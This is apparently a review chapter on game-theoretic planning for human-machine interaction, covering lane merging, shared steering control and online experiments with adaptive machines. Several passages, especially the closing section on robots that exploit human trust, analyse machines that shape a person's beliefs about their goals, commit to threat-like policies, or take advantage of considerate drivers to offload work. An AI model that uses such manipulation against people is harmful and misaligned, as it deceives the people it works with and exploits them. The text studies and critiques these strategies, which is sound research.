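| | Machine's pushes | Machine's cost | Person's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
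| Commits to both pushes at the start | 1/6, then 0 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| Makes the same plan, then replans | 1/6, then 1/15 | 0.161 | 0.397 |
| Decides at each step, and the person knows it | 0.18, then 0.07 | 0.182 | 0.380 |

If the machine can commit, its best plan is to push a little and then stop. The person knows that no more help is coming and pushes by 1/2 straight away. But once the cart is at 1/3, the machine would do better to push again, and a machine that replans will do so. The person has then pushed hard at the start because of a plan that the machine later dropped. This works like a bluff, although nobody designed it as one. A real driver would probably not fall for it repeatedly, and the machine's predictions would then be wrong.

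The third row is the *feedback Stackelberg equilibrium*. At each step the leader acts on the current state, the follower sees that action and responds, and both know this will repeat at every later step. Li, Sojoudi and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Computation of Approximate Feedback Stackelberg Equilibria* that these policies remain optimal from any later state, even if something unexpected moves the players off their path. They also give an example in which replanning a committed plan leads to quite different paths from the feedback solution, even when nothing disturbs the game.

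As with Nash equilibria, a feedback solution may not exist. Suppose a driver yields once a car has edged more than half a metre over the line and otherwise holds their speed. The car's best move would be to edge over by the smallest amount that makes the driver yield, but there is no smallest amount above half a metre. Li and colleagues explain that a solution can fail to exist in this way even if every player's cost is convex, because a follower's best response can jump. A solution does exist if all responses change smoothly enough and the players choose from a bounded set of actions.

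They write each player's decision as an optimisation problem whose constraints include the responses of later players and everyone's future policies. They then approximate the game by a series of linear-quadratic games, much as in the previous section. The method can also handle hard limits such as a minimum distance between cars. They prove that it converges quickly under certain conditions, though only to an approximate local equilibrium, and they tested it on a simulated highway merge.

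Fisac and colleagues had earlier gotten some of the benefit with less computation by splitting the planner into two levels. The upper level solves a feedback Stackelberg game over five seconds, using the simplified traffic models described earlier. It models the driver as noisily rational and stores the value of every state in advance. The lower level plans steering and acceleration for the next half second with a realistic model of the car, and adds the stored value of the state where the plan ends. The short plan therefore accounts for what the car and the driver might do over the following seconds.

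In simulation, the lower level alone failed at the harder manoeuvres. When the car started behind the person in the next lane, it overtook using the lower level alone but merged in front only when using both levels. In the overtaking test described earlier, the car stayed behind the person when using the lower level alone. With both levels and the smaller traffic model, it reached almost 40 metres per second as it passed, about 5 above its target speed.

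Fisac and colleagues extended the lower level's short horizon to two seconds and started the search from several different plans, but the car still couldn't overtake. When they tested this version with a driver who kept to a steady 24 metres per second, the planner predicted at every step that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible to make room, and the car finally had to brake abruptly. The error came from assuming that the driver knew the car's plan and would adapt to it in advance.

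### Who leads on the road?

Traffic rules determine who leads and who follows in some of these cases, but often nobody has assigned the roles. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) points out that cars can switch between leading and following, and considers both equilibria. *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022) uses a fixed rule that compares the two vehicles. Such a rule works well between cars that share it, but a human driver may not know it.

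In the earlier merge game, if the car and the driver both take themselves to be the leader, the car edges over the line while the driver holds their speed, and they reach the worst outcome in the table, with a cost of 10 each. The same mistake does less harm in the cart game. If both players push by only 1/5 because they expect the other to make up the difference, the cart stays at 3/5 and each has a cost of 0.40, which is worse than following. If both take themselves to be followers, each pushes by 2/5, which happens to give the best joint result from the previous section. In the merge game, however, two followers would both give way, and the car would miss a gap that the driver had left for it.

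In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) simulated some of these mismatches at an intersection. When two cars started from rest and both used the leader's program, one of them still yielded. With a clear leader and follower, the leader went first unless the predicted cost of a collision was high enough to make it yield. In a symmetric Nash game, both cars yielded, which avoided a crash but didn't settle which should go first. So a conflict over roles need not cause a collision if both cars keep replanning and both heavily penalize coming too close. But these were two programs with the same cost function, and a person may be willing to wait longer before yielding.

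In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020), every driver who considers a lane change plays their own game as leader. Drivers don't know each other's costs, so the others may not respond as the leader predicts. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) uses a more cautious follower, which can't see the leader's action instantly and so chooses the action with the best worst case. A leader can influence such a follower only by changing the state in which the follower next decides.

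A human driver can also become the leader in a game with a self-driving car. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a narrow bridge where a self-driving car has the right of way, but a person drives at it until it backs off. If drivers learn that a car will always avoid a collision, they can commit to going first, and the car's best response is to yield.

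### Aggressive cars and the courtesy term

Fisac and colleagues object that a planner of this kind treats the driver as a pure follower, who adapts to the car and never tries to influence it. They tested this by adding Sadigh and colleagues' influence term to their own lower-level planner. In the harder merge, the car then moved into the left lane before it had passed the driver, apparently because the planner relied on the driver making room, and the cars collided. In other situations the term made no difference, so they left it out.

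Sadigh's later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the planner's actions as more assertive and more efficient, and in many settings safer. One reply to the charge of aggression is that the planner should treat its predictions of the driver as less certain. When Fisac and colleagues made the predicted driver much more random, the car stopped trying to overtake and stayed behind. The other reply is that designers can give the driver's interests more weight in the cost function, as noted earlier.

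Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, propose a way of doing this. They keep the leader-follower model but charge the car for any extra cost that it causes the driver:

$$J_M = J_M^{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\{0,\; J_H - J_H^{\text{alt}}\}.$$

Here $J_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative situation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of courtesy. The car gets no reward for making the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues base this on the finding that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

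"Courteous Autonomous Cars" measures how much worse off a car's behavior leaves a human driver compared with one of three alternatives: the car isn't there, the car does whatever is best for the driver, or the car carries on as before. The choice of alternative can determine who goes first. In one simulation, a person wants to turn right while the car approaches from their left. If the alternative is that the car carries on at the same speed, going first leaves the person no worse off, so the courteous car goes first. Under either of the other two alternatives, it slows down and lets the person turn.

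The cart shows how much can depend on this choice. With the machine as leader, the person's cost is 0.32, compared with 0.5 if they moved the cart alone. If the alternative is no machine, the courtesy term is therefore zero, and the machine counts as courteous while still pushing by only 1/5, as it would without the term. If the alternative is a machine that does all the work, the person's cost under that alternative is 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the machine then pushes by 3/7, and the person's cost drops to 0.163.

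In simulated lane changes with a higher $\lambda$, the car left a larger gap or merged behind the person. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the car's lane and a third car was following it. With a high enough $\lambda$, the automated car backed up to block the third car so that the person could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues describe this as collaborative, though they doubt it would be practical on real roads. The maneuver also shows a limit of the definition, because the car was courteous to one driver by blocking another whose costs didn't count.

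### Drivers who care about others

Sun and colleagues also asked whether people drive courteously. They took 153 lane changes from recordings of a California highway, learned cost functions from 100 of them with and without a courtesy term, and tested the results on the other 53. The version with courtesy predicted paths closer to the real ones, with larger gaps for the driver behind. This improvement on the test data suggests that a purely selfish cost function leaves out something about how people drive, whereas a better fit to the training data would be expected from any extra term.

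*Social value orientation*, an idea from psychology, is another way to describe this. It represents how much a person cares about somebody else as an angle $\theta$:

$$J_1' = \cos\theta\, J_1 + \sin\theta\, J_2.$$

A player with a social value orientation of 0 degrees is selfish, one at 45 degrees weighs both players' costs equally, and one at 90 degrees counts only the other's cost. Players with negative angles want the other to do badly. According to *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024), Schwarting and colleagues brought the idea into robotics in 2019. They estimated drivers' orientations from their paths in highway merges and left turns across traffic, then used these estimates to predict what the drivers would do.

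More concern for others doesn't always lower the players' costs. In the one-step cart game without a leader, two players at 45 degrees each push by 2/5 and reach the best joint result, a cost of 0.20 each. As both angles approach 90 degrees, each push approaches 1/2 and each cost approaches 0.25, which is worse than for two selfish players. Calderone and Oishi show that in some quadratic games the equilibrium actions grow without limit as the angles change.

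Considerate people are also easier to exploit. If the person is at 45 degrees and a selfish machine leads, the machine pushes by only 1/10 and the person by 3/5. The machine's cost falls to 0.10, and the person's rises to 0.45, which is almost what it would be with no help. A car that estimates drivers' orientation could use the estimate to predict their behavior more accurately or to pick out the ones it can cut in front of, depending on its own cost function.

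### Predicting real lane changes

All of these planners rely on a model of the driver, and the tests so far took place mostly in simulators. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt the driver model of Sadigh and colleagues and compared it with real traffic. They used 5,581 single lane changes to the left from drone recordings of German highways. For each one, they tried to learn the weights of the driver's reward. They then put a simulated driver with those weights in the same starting position and watched what it did.

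The learning failed for 2,302 of the lane changes, or 41 percent. In nearly all of these, the procedure seemed to be heading for a reward that favoured departing from the driver's preferred speed. (The researchers had set this to the highest speed recorded for that vehicle.) The other 3,279 simulated drivers behaved as follows:

| Simulated driver's behaviour | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Changed lanes, as the real driver had | 40.2% |
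| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind another vehicle | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

The test favored the model because each simulated driver faced the same situation its weights were learned from and knew in advance how all the other vehicles would move. Even so, the model reproduced less than a quarter of the lane changes when the cases in which learning failed are included.

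In successful lane changes, the simulated drivers behaved roughly like real ones, closing in on the vehicle ahead and then moving over. But they moved over later, with a smaller gap and less time left before a collision. When they stayed in their lane, the simulated drivers tailgated, whereas real drivers drop back and catch up around a distance they find comfortable.

Some of these failures may come from the rebuilt version rather than the general approach. The simulated drivers planned only a fifth of a second ahead, or about six metres at the average speed in the data, which makes collisions hard to avoid whatever the reward. The recordings also contain only lane changes among human drivers, so they can't show how people respond to an automated car.

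Siebinga and colleagues did not test a complete car, and they note that a controller might drive safely despite poor predictions. But a leader is particularly vulnerable to prediction errors because it compares many plans and picks the one with the most favourable predicted response. It will therefore tend to pick plans for which the prediction is too optimistic, such as a merge in which the model wrongly predicts that the driver will brake.

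## Shared control and experiments with people in quadratic games

Engineers use linear-quadratic games to design *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a machine jointly control one device. These games suit a steering assistant, for example, because its adjustments are small and continuous. The assistant also shares the wheel with its driver for hours, so it can keep measuring the driver's responses and correcting its predictions, whereas a car merging in front of a stranger has only a few seconds to find out how that driver responds. The games are also simple enough for people to play in an experiment, so researchers can check whether people reach the predicted equilibria.

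### Two controllers of one vehicle

The simplest way to share control is to mix the two commands. If the driver's command is $v$ and the assistant's is $u$, the vehicle receives

$$\lambda v + (1-\lambda)u,$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, review many rules for setting $\lambda$. Some reduce the driver's share when the driver seems drowsy or steers dangerously. Such a rule leaves out how the driver will react to having less control.

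A game includes that reaction by treating the driver and the assistant as two controllers of one system,

$$\dot{x} = A x + B_M u + B_H v,$$

each with its own quadratic cost. This is the linear-quadratic game from earlier in continuous time, which engineers call a *differential game*, and Riccati equations again give each player's gains. Wang and colleagues date the use of games between driver and assistant to 2011. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* applies the same idea to a person and a robot in physical contact, with a cost function for each partner.

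Suppose a driver wants to move one metre to the left to avoid a pothole, but a lane-keeping assistant is penalized for leaving the middle of the lane. If the driver steers by $v$ and the assistant by $u$, the car moves by $x = u + v$. The driver's cost could be $(x-1)^2 + v^2$ and the assistant's $x^2 + u^2$. Without the assistant, the driver would steer by 1/2 and the car would move half a metre. At the Nash equilibrium, the driver steers by 2/3 and the assistant steers back by 1/3. The car moves only a third of a metre, and the driver's cost rises from 0.50 to 0.89.

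Wang and colleagues describe the Nash scheme similarly, with the assistant compensating for what it treats as the driver's errors while the driver tries to neutralise the assistant. In a cooperative scheme, both would minimise the sum of the two costs. Each would then steer 1/5 to the left, and the costs would be 0.40 for the driver and 0.20 for the assistant, both lower than at the Nash equilibrium.

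Some evidence suggests that people who share a physical task behave more like Nash players. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks in which the players tried to minimise effort. Pairs of people mostly ended up at Nash solutions, but individuals who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution. The players were all human, so the result supports the usual model of the person in shared control but doesn't test how people respond to a machine.

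### Estimating the person's cost

To solve the game, the assistant needs the person's cost function. Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, estimates it during use, in a loop with three steps:

1. Estimate the person's gains from recent states and actions.
2. Find a quadratic cost function for which those gains would be an equilibrium policy.
3. Choose a new cost function for the machine, so that the resulting equilibrium does well on an overall objective that the designer has written down.

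The first step is a least-squares fit that gives older data less weight. In Varga's simulation, each new measurement reduces the weight of every earlier one by 1.5 percent, so a measurement's weight halves after about 46 more measurements. The second step uses the Riccati equations, which normally give the gains from known costs, to estimate the costs from the gains. Once the gains are known, the equations are linear in the unknown cost weights, and the program looks for the weights that violate them least. It needs a constraint to rule out the useless solution in which all the weights are zero. Several sets of weights may also fit real data about equally well, in which case the starting guess affects the result.

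We can't infer what the person cares about from their gains alone, because those gains also depend on the machine. In the cart example, if the machine pushes by 1/2 instead of 1/3, the person's best response falls from 1/3 to 1/4, although their cost function hasn't changed. If we ignored the machine's extra effort, we would estimate that the person's effort cost had risen from 1 to 5/3. Varga's method avoids this mistake by using both players' gains. But the person's cost function may change when the machine's does, which Varga compares to a chicken-and-egg problem. Varga proposes to keep repeating the loop.

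Varga tested the method on a simulated road-maintenance vehicle with a mechanical arm. A simulated person controlled the arm while the automation steered the vehicle. After a minute, the person's weight on errors in the arm's position dropped from 50 to 0.5, to represent tiredness or fog, and their gain on that error fell from 3.16 to 0.72. The automation, which updated every second, took over more of the correction. After the change, the arm's average error was about one-eleventh of what it was with automation that didn't adapt.

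The simulated operator minimised a quadratic cost, so this test can't show whether people do. Varga also had a person control the arm with a joystick while the program ran 25 times a second. The arm followed its path more closely with adaptation, but this was a demonstration without statistics. Varga planned a study with many participants to measure the benefit.

*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* reports a somewhat stronger test of the estimates. Ten participants tracked a target with a robot's help, with on-screen instructions to be active for one minute and passive for another. In the active minute, the estimated weight they placed on position rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds. In the passive minute, it quickly fell to almost nothing. The estimates therefore show whether somebody is trying. It is harder to say whether the method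 recovers the right weights, because nobody has an independent measurement of them.

An assistant that does more whenever the person does less could lead the person to do even less. In the cart example, doing less is the person's best response to more assistance. Wang and colleagues list complacency and loss of expertise among the risks of badly designed shared control. A controller that increases its help when the driver's gain falls would have trouble distinguishing a tired driver from one who has learned to rely on it.

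### Deciding who is in control

Some devices switch control between the person and the machine. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) models the switch as a game in which the person and the machine have the same cost function. At each step, each player can do nothing or request a change, which adds to the cost. If the person is in control, the machine takes over only if both request it. If the machine is in control, the person's request succeeds with probability $p$ if made alone, and with certainty if the machine requests the change too.

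Let $V^H$ and $V^M$ be the remaining cost with the person or the machine in control, and let $k_H$ and $k_M$ be the costs of their requests. The person should hand over control if

$$V^H - V^M \ge k_H + k_M,$$

and it is worth the person's while to take over alone if

$$p\,(V^M - V^H) \ge k_H.$$

The solver can again work backwards with matrices if the system is linear, the costs are quadratic, and both players' steering policies are fixed beforehand.

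Even a shared cost doesn't guarantee a good decision. In one of Banik and Hovakimyan's numerical examples, a request costs the person 0.35 and the machine 0.20, and $p$ is 0.4. Suppose the machine is in control and the person could save 0.70 by taking over. Neither would gain by requesting the change alone, because the expected saving is only 0.28, so doing nothing is an equilibrium. Requesting it together is a better equilibrium, because it saves 0.70 at a total cost of 0.55. Banik and Hovakimyan describe their solution as unique, but their payoffs allow both equilibria in this case, and their rule selects doing nothing.

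The meaning of $p$ is also unclear. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that it reflects a mismatch between what the person and the machine want, and that it would be 1 if their aims were perfectly aligned. But the two share a cost function, so it is hard to see how their aims could differ. They also note that nobody can measure $p$ directly. A second version sets $p$ to 1 and gives the players different costs. But when the person is in control, its solution requires both players to agree on how much a change of control would raise or lower the remaining cost, so it covers only a narrow kind of disagreement. Banik and Hovakimyan tested the approach by simulating a car on a road with one bend. No people took part, so it is still unknown whether drivers would take over when the equilibrium predicts.

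### People playing against a machine they can't see

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, compared equilibrium predictions directly with what people did. They ran three experiments online, each with 20 different people. (The numbers below come from the 2023 preprint. *Scientific Reports* published a journal version in August 2025.)

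Participants moved a cursor left or right, which set a number $h$ between −1 and 1, and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height was the square root of their cost, which also depended on a number $m$ that the machine chose. The screen didn't show $m$ or the machine's cost. The two cost functions were

$$c_H = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125},$$
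$$c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm.$$

The researchers chose them so that different kinds of equilibrium would be in different places. The costs in the table follow from the formulas.

| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Mutually consistent expectations | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
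| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

**Changing how fast the machine adapts.** In the first experiment, the machine moved its action downhill on its own cost 60 times a second:

$$m_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,m_t + \alpha h_t.$$

The adaptation rate $\alpha$ took seven values from 0 to 1, and each person played two 40-second trials at each value. At $\alpha = 0$ the researchers held $m$ at −0.2. At $\alpha = 1$ the machine copied the person's action almost instantly.

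The machine's aim is the same at every rate above zero, but the person faces a different problem. If $m$ stays still while they move the cursor, the bar is smallest at $h = \tfrac{1}{3}m - \tfrac{2}{15}$, which leads to the Nash equilibrium. If $m$ follows at once, the bar shows the cost of $h$ and $m$ moving together, which is

$$\tfrac{2}{5}h^2 - \tfrac{4}{25}h + \tfrac{12}{125},$$

and this is lowest at $h = 0.2$. The person then leads without having to know that there is a follower. At $\alpha = 0.003$ the machine needs between five and six seconds to close most of the gap to a new $h$, and at 0.1 it needs about a sixth of a second, so what the person experiences depends on how long they wait before judging a move.

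People's actions shifted from the Nash to the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine's rate rose. When the machine was held still, their actions did not differ significantly from the Nash prediction (t = 1.3, P = 0.20) but were far from the Stackelberg prediction (t = −26.9). At the fastest rate, they did not differ significantly from the Stackelberg prediction (t = −0.7, P = 0.49) but were far from the Nash prediction (t = 21.2). The researchers had held the machine at its Nash action in the first case, so people only had to find the best response to a constant, which makes the Nash result less impressive. The shift is more informative, because changing the machine's rate would not have moved the point where play settles if people had simply lowered their cost while treating $m$ as fixed.

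The person did much better with the faster machine, but the machine itself did no better, since its predicted cost is 0.020 at both equilibria. As on the narrow bridge in the previous section, a machine that reliably adapts lets the other player lead.

**Estimating the person's policy.** In the second experiment, the machine used a policy $m = Lh$ and tried to learn how the person responded. It played pairs of 20-second trials that differed only by a small constant added to $m$. Dividing the change in the person's typical action by the change in its own gave an estimate $\hat{L}_H$ of the slope of the person's policy. The machine then adopted the best policy for that estimate,

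$$L = \frac{1 - 2\hat{L}_H}{1 - \hat{L}_H},$$

and the next pair of trials began. It started with $\hat{L}_H = 0$, which gives $m = h$, so play began at the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading.

In theory, $L$ settles at about 1.35 and the person's slope at about −0.54. At these values, each side's expectation of how the other responds is correct, and each policy is the best one given that expectation. Economists call this a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*. After ten rounds, the slopes of both policies had moved away from their starting values and didn't differ significantly from these predictions. The actions moved toward the predicted point but stopped significantly short of it.

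Learning about the person left the machine worse off, since its cost at the predicted equilibrium is more than twice its starting value, while the person's cost is lower. The machine chose each new policy as the best response to how the person had just been responding, but the person then responded differently to the new policy. A machine can therefore have an accurate model of the person and still lose influence if it doesn't account for how its own policy changes the person's responses.

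### Committing to a policy instead of an action

The third experiment gave the machine a much stronger form of leadership, which the cart example shows in an extreme form. In the previous section, the leading machine committed to a push. Suppose it instead commits to a rule for answering the person's push:

$$u = 3(1 + v).$$

The quantity $1 + v$ is the distance that remains after the person has pushed. The machine threatens to push the cart three times that distance in the wrong direction. The cart then ends at $4(1+v)$, and the person's cost is

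$$16(1+v)^2 + v^2,$$

which is lowest at $v = -16/17$. The person does nearly all the work, so the machine hardly has to carry out its threat. It pushes by 3/17, and the cart ends at 4/17.

| Arrangement | Machine's cost | Person's cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Machine commits to a push | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| Machine commits to $u = 3(1+v)$ | 0.087 | 0.941 |
| Person moves the cart alone | – | 0.500 |

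The person would be much better off with no machine. Raising the factor from 3 to 10 makes the threat harsher, which lowers the machine's cost to about 0.015 and raises the person's to 0.99. The machine has no best policy in this example, because it can always gain a little by threatening more.

Game theorists call a game in which the leader commits to a policy like this a *reverse Stackelberg* game. The machine doesn't deceive the person, who does best by believing that it will follow the policy. But the machine must really be committed, because if the person refused to push, the policy would require it to push by 3, at a cost of 25, when helping would have a cost of only 0.5. The backward recursion for feedback equilibria rules out such threats because it requires every action to be the best one at the time it is taken. A planner built on those equilibria would therefore never find this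 kind of influence, although a designer can easily program a machine to follow a fixed rule regardless of the cost.

Chasnov and colleagues had the machine search for such a policy. It again played $m = Lh$ in pairs of 20-second trials, but this time the slope $L$ differed slightly between the two trials in a pair. Starting from $L = 1$ as before, the machine compared its costs in the two trials and moved $L$ in the direction that lowered its cost. It repeated this for ten rounds.

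The predicted end point is $L = 5/11$. If both players start at zero, the machine's optimum, and the person moves right, the person's cost rises at first by 2/15 per unit of $h$. But the machine follows by 5/11 of a unit, and each unit of $m$ lowers the person's cost by 22/75, which offsets this increase exactly. The two effects also cancel if the person moves left. The person therefore can't make their bar any smaller by leaving zero, even though it would be smaller at many combinations of $h$ and $m$ that the machine's policy rules out.

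By the last round, people's actions had moved most of the way from the Stackelberg starting point to zero. They were clearly different from the starting point (t = −7.5) and not significantly different from zero (t = 2.1, P = 0.07). The machine's cost was also not significantly above its minimum of zero (P = 0.07). But the final slope of the machine's policy was still significantly above the predicted 5/11 (t = 3.3, P = 0.01), and the slope of the person's policy also differed from its predicted value.

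These P values are close enough to 0.05 that "converged" seems too strong. The paper also gives 19 degrees of freedom for every test, which is correct for 20 people, but this experiment's t values, effect sizes and P values fit about ten data points. With 20 data points, a t value of 2.1 would be right at the threshold for a significant difference from the prediction. People clearly shifted a long way towards the machine's optimum, but the evidence that they ended up exactly there is weak.

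According to the paper, the machine gained at the person's expense. This is true compared with the start of the experiment, when the person led and had a cost of 0.080. At the machine's optimum, the person's cost is 0.096, but both players are better off there than at the Nash equilibrium, where the person's cost is 0.144. The committed policy in the cart example is much more harmful. Whether this kind of influence hurts the person depends on the two cost functions and on the outcome used for comparison.

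Several repetitions suggest that the result doesn't depend on one choice of numbers. Starting the search from $L = 0$ led to the same end point. In another version with 18 people, the researchers moved the machine's optimum to nine different points, and play shifted towards each one. They also repeated all three experiments with cost functions that weren't quadratic, again with 20 people each, and found the same three shifts.

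### How the display changes the outcome

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the adaptation-rate experiment with each player choosing one or two numbers. Thirty people played each version. In the main version, both players chose two numbers, and the person's predicted action was −0.25 in both dimensions at the Nash equilibrium and 0.25 at the Stackelberg equilibrium. A circle on the screen grew with the person's cost. The shift from Nash to Stackelberg appeared again, so it isn't limited to one-dimensional actions.

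Another 30 people had more information. Instead of the circle, they saw a small map of shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what their cost would be at nearby positions. Their actions still shifted with the machine's speed, but were generally closer to the Nash equilibrium than those of people who saw only the circle.

A likely reason is that the map showed the cost of each nearby position with the machine's current action held fixed. A Nash equilibrium is based on the same calculation, which is wrong when the machine reacts. If the machine was fast, a person who followed the map towards a lighter dot would find that the dot was no longer light when they got there. The Nash equilibrium is worse for the person in this game, so accurate information about current costs led them towards a worse outcome.

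A weakness of the comparison is that the program recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the map. If the machine also updated once per sample, it adapted more slowly in the map version even at the same adaptation rate, and that alone would move play towards the Nash equilibrium.

### A cost that somebody else chose

In all of these games, the researchers told people what to minimise and showed them the result continuously. People then came close to the best response against several kinds of machine and with several cost functions. This is good evidence for one part of the models in the earlier sections, that knowing people's costs is enough to predict how they respond to a machine's policy. But drivers aren't assigned a cost function, so it has to be inferred from their behaviour, and Siebinga and colleagues often failed to recover one from real lane changes.

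The stakes were also low. Chasnov and colleagues paid every participant two dollars regardless of the bar's height, so losing to the machine affected nothing that participants cared about outside the game. Someone with more at stake, such as a commuter whose trip got longer every day, might start to look for the cause.

Participants had little chance to reason about the machine here, since they could not see its action, and none of the written comments in the paper's supplement mentions another player. This probably helped the machine in the policy-search experiment. Its method assumes that people respond to each policy without considering how their response will affect later ones. A person who knew that the machine was adjusting its policy could make the bar taller for a while to push the policy in a direction that was better for them. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that people could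 counter the machine by reasoning this way, but say they saw no sign of it.

The policy search is still the most worrying result for a designer who relies on limiting the machine's information. The machine never estimated the person's cost function and needed no model of how people make decisions. It compared its own costs over 20 short trials, less than seven minutes of play in total, and found a policy under which people who were doing their best for themselves did nearly what was best for the machine.

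## When the person does not know the machine's goal

A driver can see another car but not its cost function, and has to guess from its movements whether it will force its way in or wait. A machine can therefore change what a person does by changing what they believe about its goal, even when the physical situation stays the same. The earlier games left out this kind of influence.

In the cart example, suppose the machine's cost is $x^2 + \theta u^2$ and the person doesn't know $\theta$, the weight on the machine's effort. If the person knew $\theta$, the machine would push by $1/(2\theta+1)$ at the Nash equilibrium and the person would push by $\theta/(2\theta+1)$, so the person would do more of the work when $\theta$ is larger.

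Now the person and the machine play two rounds, each with a new cart at position 1. The true price is 1, and the person starts with the right estimate, so they first push by 1/3. After the first round, they work out which price would explain the machine's push and use that estimate in the second round.

| | Machine's first push | Person's new estimate | Machine's total cost | Person's total cost |
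| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine plays the Nash equilibrium | 0.333 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Machine plans for the person's estimate | 0.255 | 1.46 | 0.431 | 0.518 |

Pushing less in the first round raises the machine's cost in that round by 0.012 but lowers its cost in the second by 0.025, because the person overestimates the machine's cost of effort and pushes harder. The first cart has no physical effect on the second, so the machine's first-round push affects the second round only by changing what the person believes.

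### Four models of the person

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, compare four assumptions that a robot's planner could make about such a person. In all four, the planner has the person's cost function as well as the robot's own. (A machine that is uncertain about the person faces a different problem.)

- The person knows the robot's goal. The robot plays its part in the ordinary Nash equilibrium and makes no use of the person's uncertainty.
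- The robot can teach the person any goal. The planner picks the goal that would make the person most helpful and assumes that they already believe in it, without asking how they would come to do so.
- The person reasons fully. They realise that the robot may be acting to change their belief, and they interpret its actions accordingly.
- The person is trusting. They learn from the robot's actions, but assume that it acts as if they already knew its goal.

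Let $b$ be the person's belief about the goal $\theta$, and let $u^N(\theta)$ be the robot's actions at the Nash equilibrium if everyone knew $\theta$. The trusting person then chooses

$$v = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\left[\, J_H(x_0, u^N(\theta), v) \,\right].$$

A person who reasons fully would replace $u^N(\theta)$ with the robot's real policy, which takes the person's belief into account. The trusting person can correct a mistaken belief about the robot's goal, but they can't learn that the robot is trying to influence them.

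This assumption turns the game into a planning problem with one player, which a computer can solve in four steps:

1. Solve the ordinary game for every goal that the robot might have.
2. Use these solutions to predict the person's action in each state, given their belief.
3. Use the person's learning rule to predict how each robot action would change that belief.
4. Plan the robot's actions, treating the belief as part of the state.

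The state now changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, v(x_t, b_t)), \qquad b_{t+1} = g(b_t, x_t, u_t),$$

and the only thing left to choose is $u_t$. The belief has become one more quantity for the robot to move, like the position of the cart.

The third step fails when the person reasons fully, because their interpretation of an action depends on the machine's policy, which the solver hasn't found yet. In the cart example, a person who knew that a machine with a price of 1 pushes by 0.255 would correctly infer the price from that push. But the machine's best push would then change, so the solver has to find the policy and the interpretation together.

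More recent planners also try to change their partners' beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) applies this approach to learning programs, without rewarding deception or cooperation as such. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) applies it to drivers' beliefs about whether a merging car will give way.

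### One plate or two

Losey and Sadigh compare the four models with an example in which a person and a robot set a table. In each of two time steps, either the person or the robot, but not both, can bring up to two plates. At the end, each gets a reward of 1 for every plate on the table. Bringing $u$ plates subtracts $\theta_M u^2$ from the robot's total reward or $\theta_H u^2$ from the person's. The true values are $\theta_M = 0.2$ and $\theta_H = 0.25$.

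If the robot expects no help, its payoff in each step from bringing $u$ plates is $u - \theta_M u^2$. Bringing two plates is best if $\theta_M$ is below 1/3, one plate if $\theta_M$ is between 1/3 and 1, and none if $\theta_M$ is above 1. A trusting person who sees the robot bring one plate therefore concludes that $\theta_M$ is at least 1/3, and brings two plates in the next step.

The robot's true penalty for bringing plates, $\theta_M$, is only 0.2. If it brought two plates each time, its reward would be $4 - 8\theta_M = 2.4$. If it brings one and the person then brings two, its reward is $3 - \theta_M = 2.8$. This trick increases the robot's reward whenever $\theta_M$ is above 1/7. A fully reasoning person can do the same calculation, so they can infer from a single plate only that $\theta_M$ is between 1/7 and 1.

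The outcome then depends on which prices the person thought likely beforehand. Losey and Sadigh try two priors: a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.5, and a Boltzmann distribution that makes low prices much more likely.

| Model of the person | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the goal | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Can be taught any goal | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
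| Reasons fully, uniform prior | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
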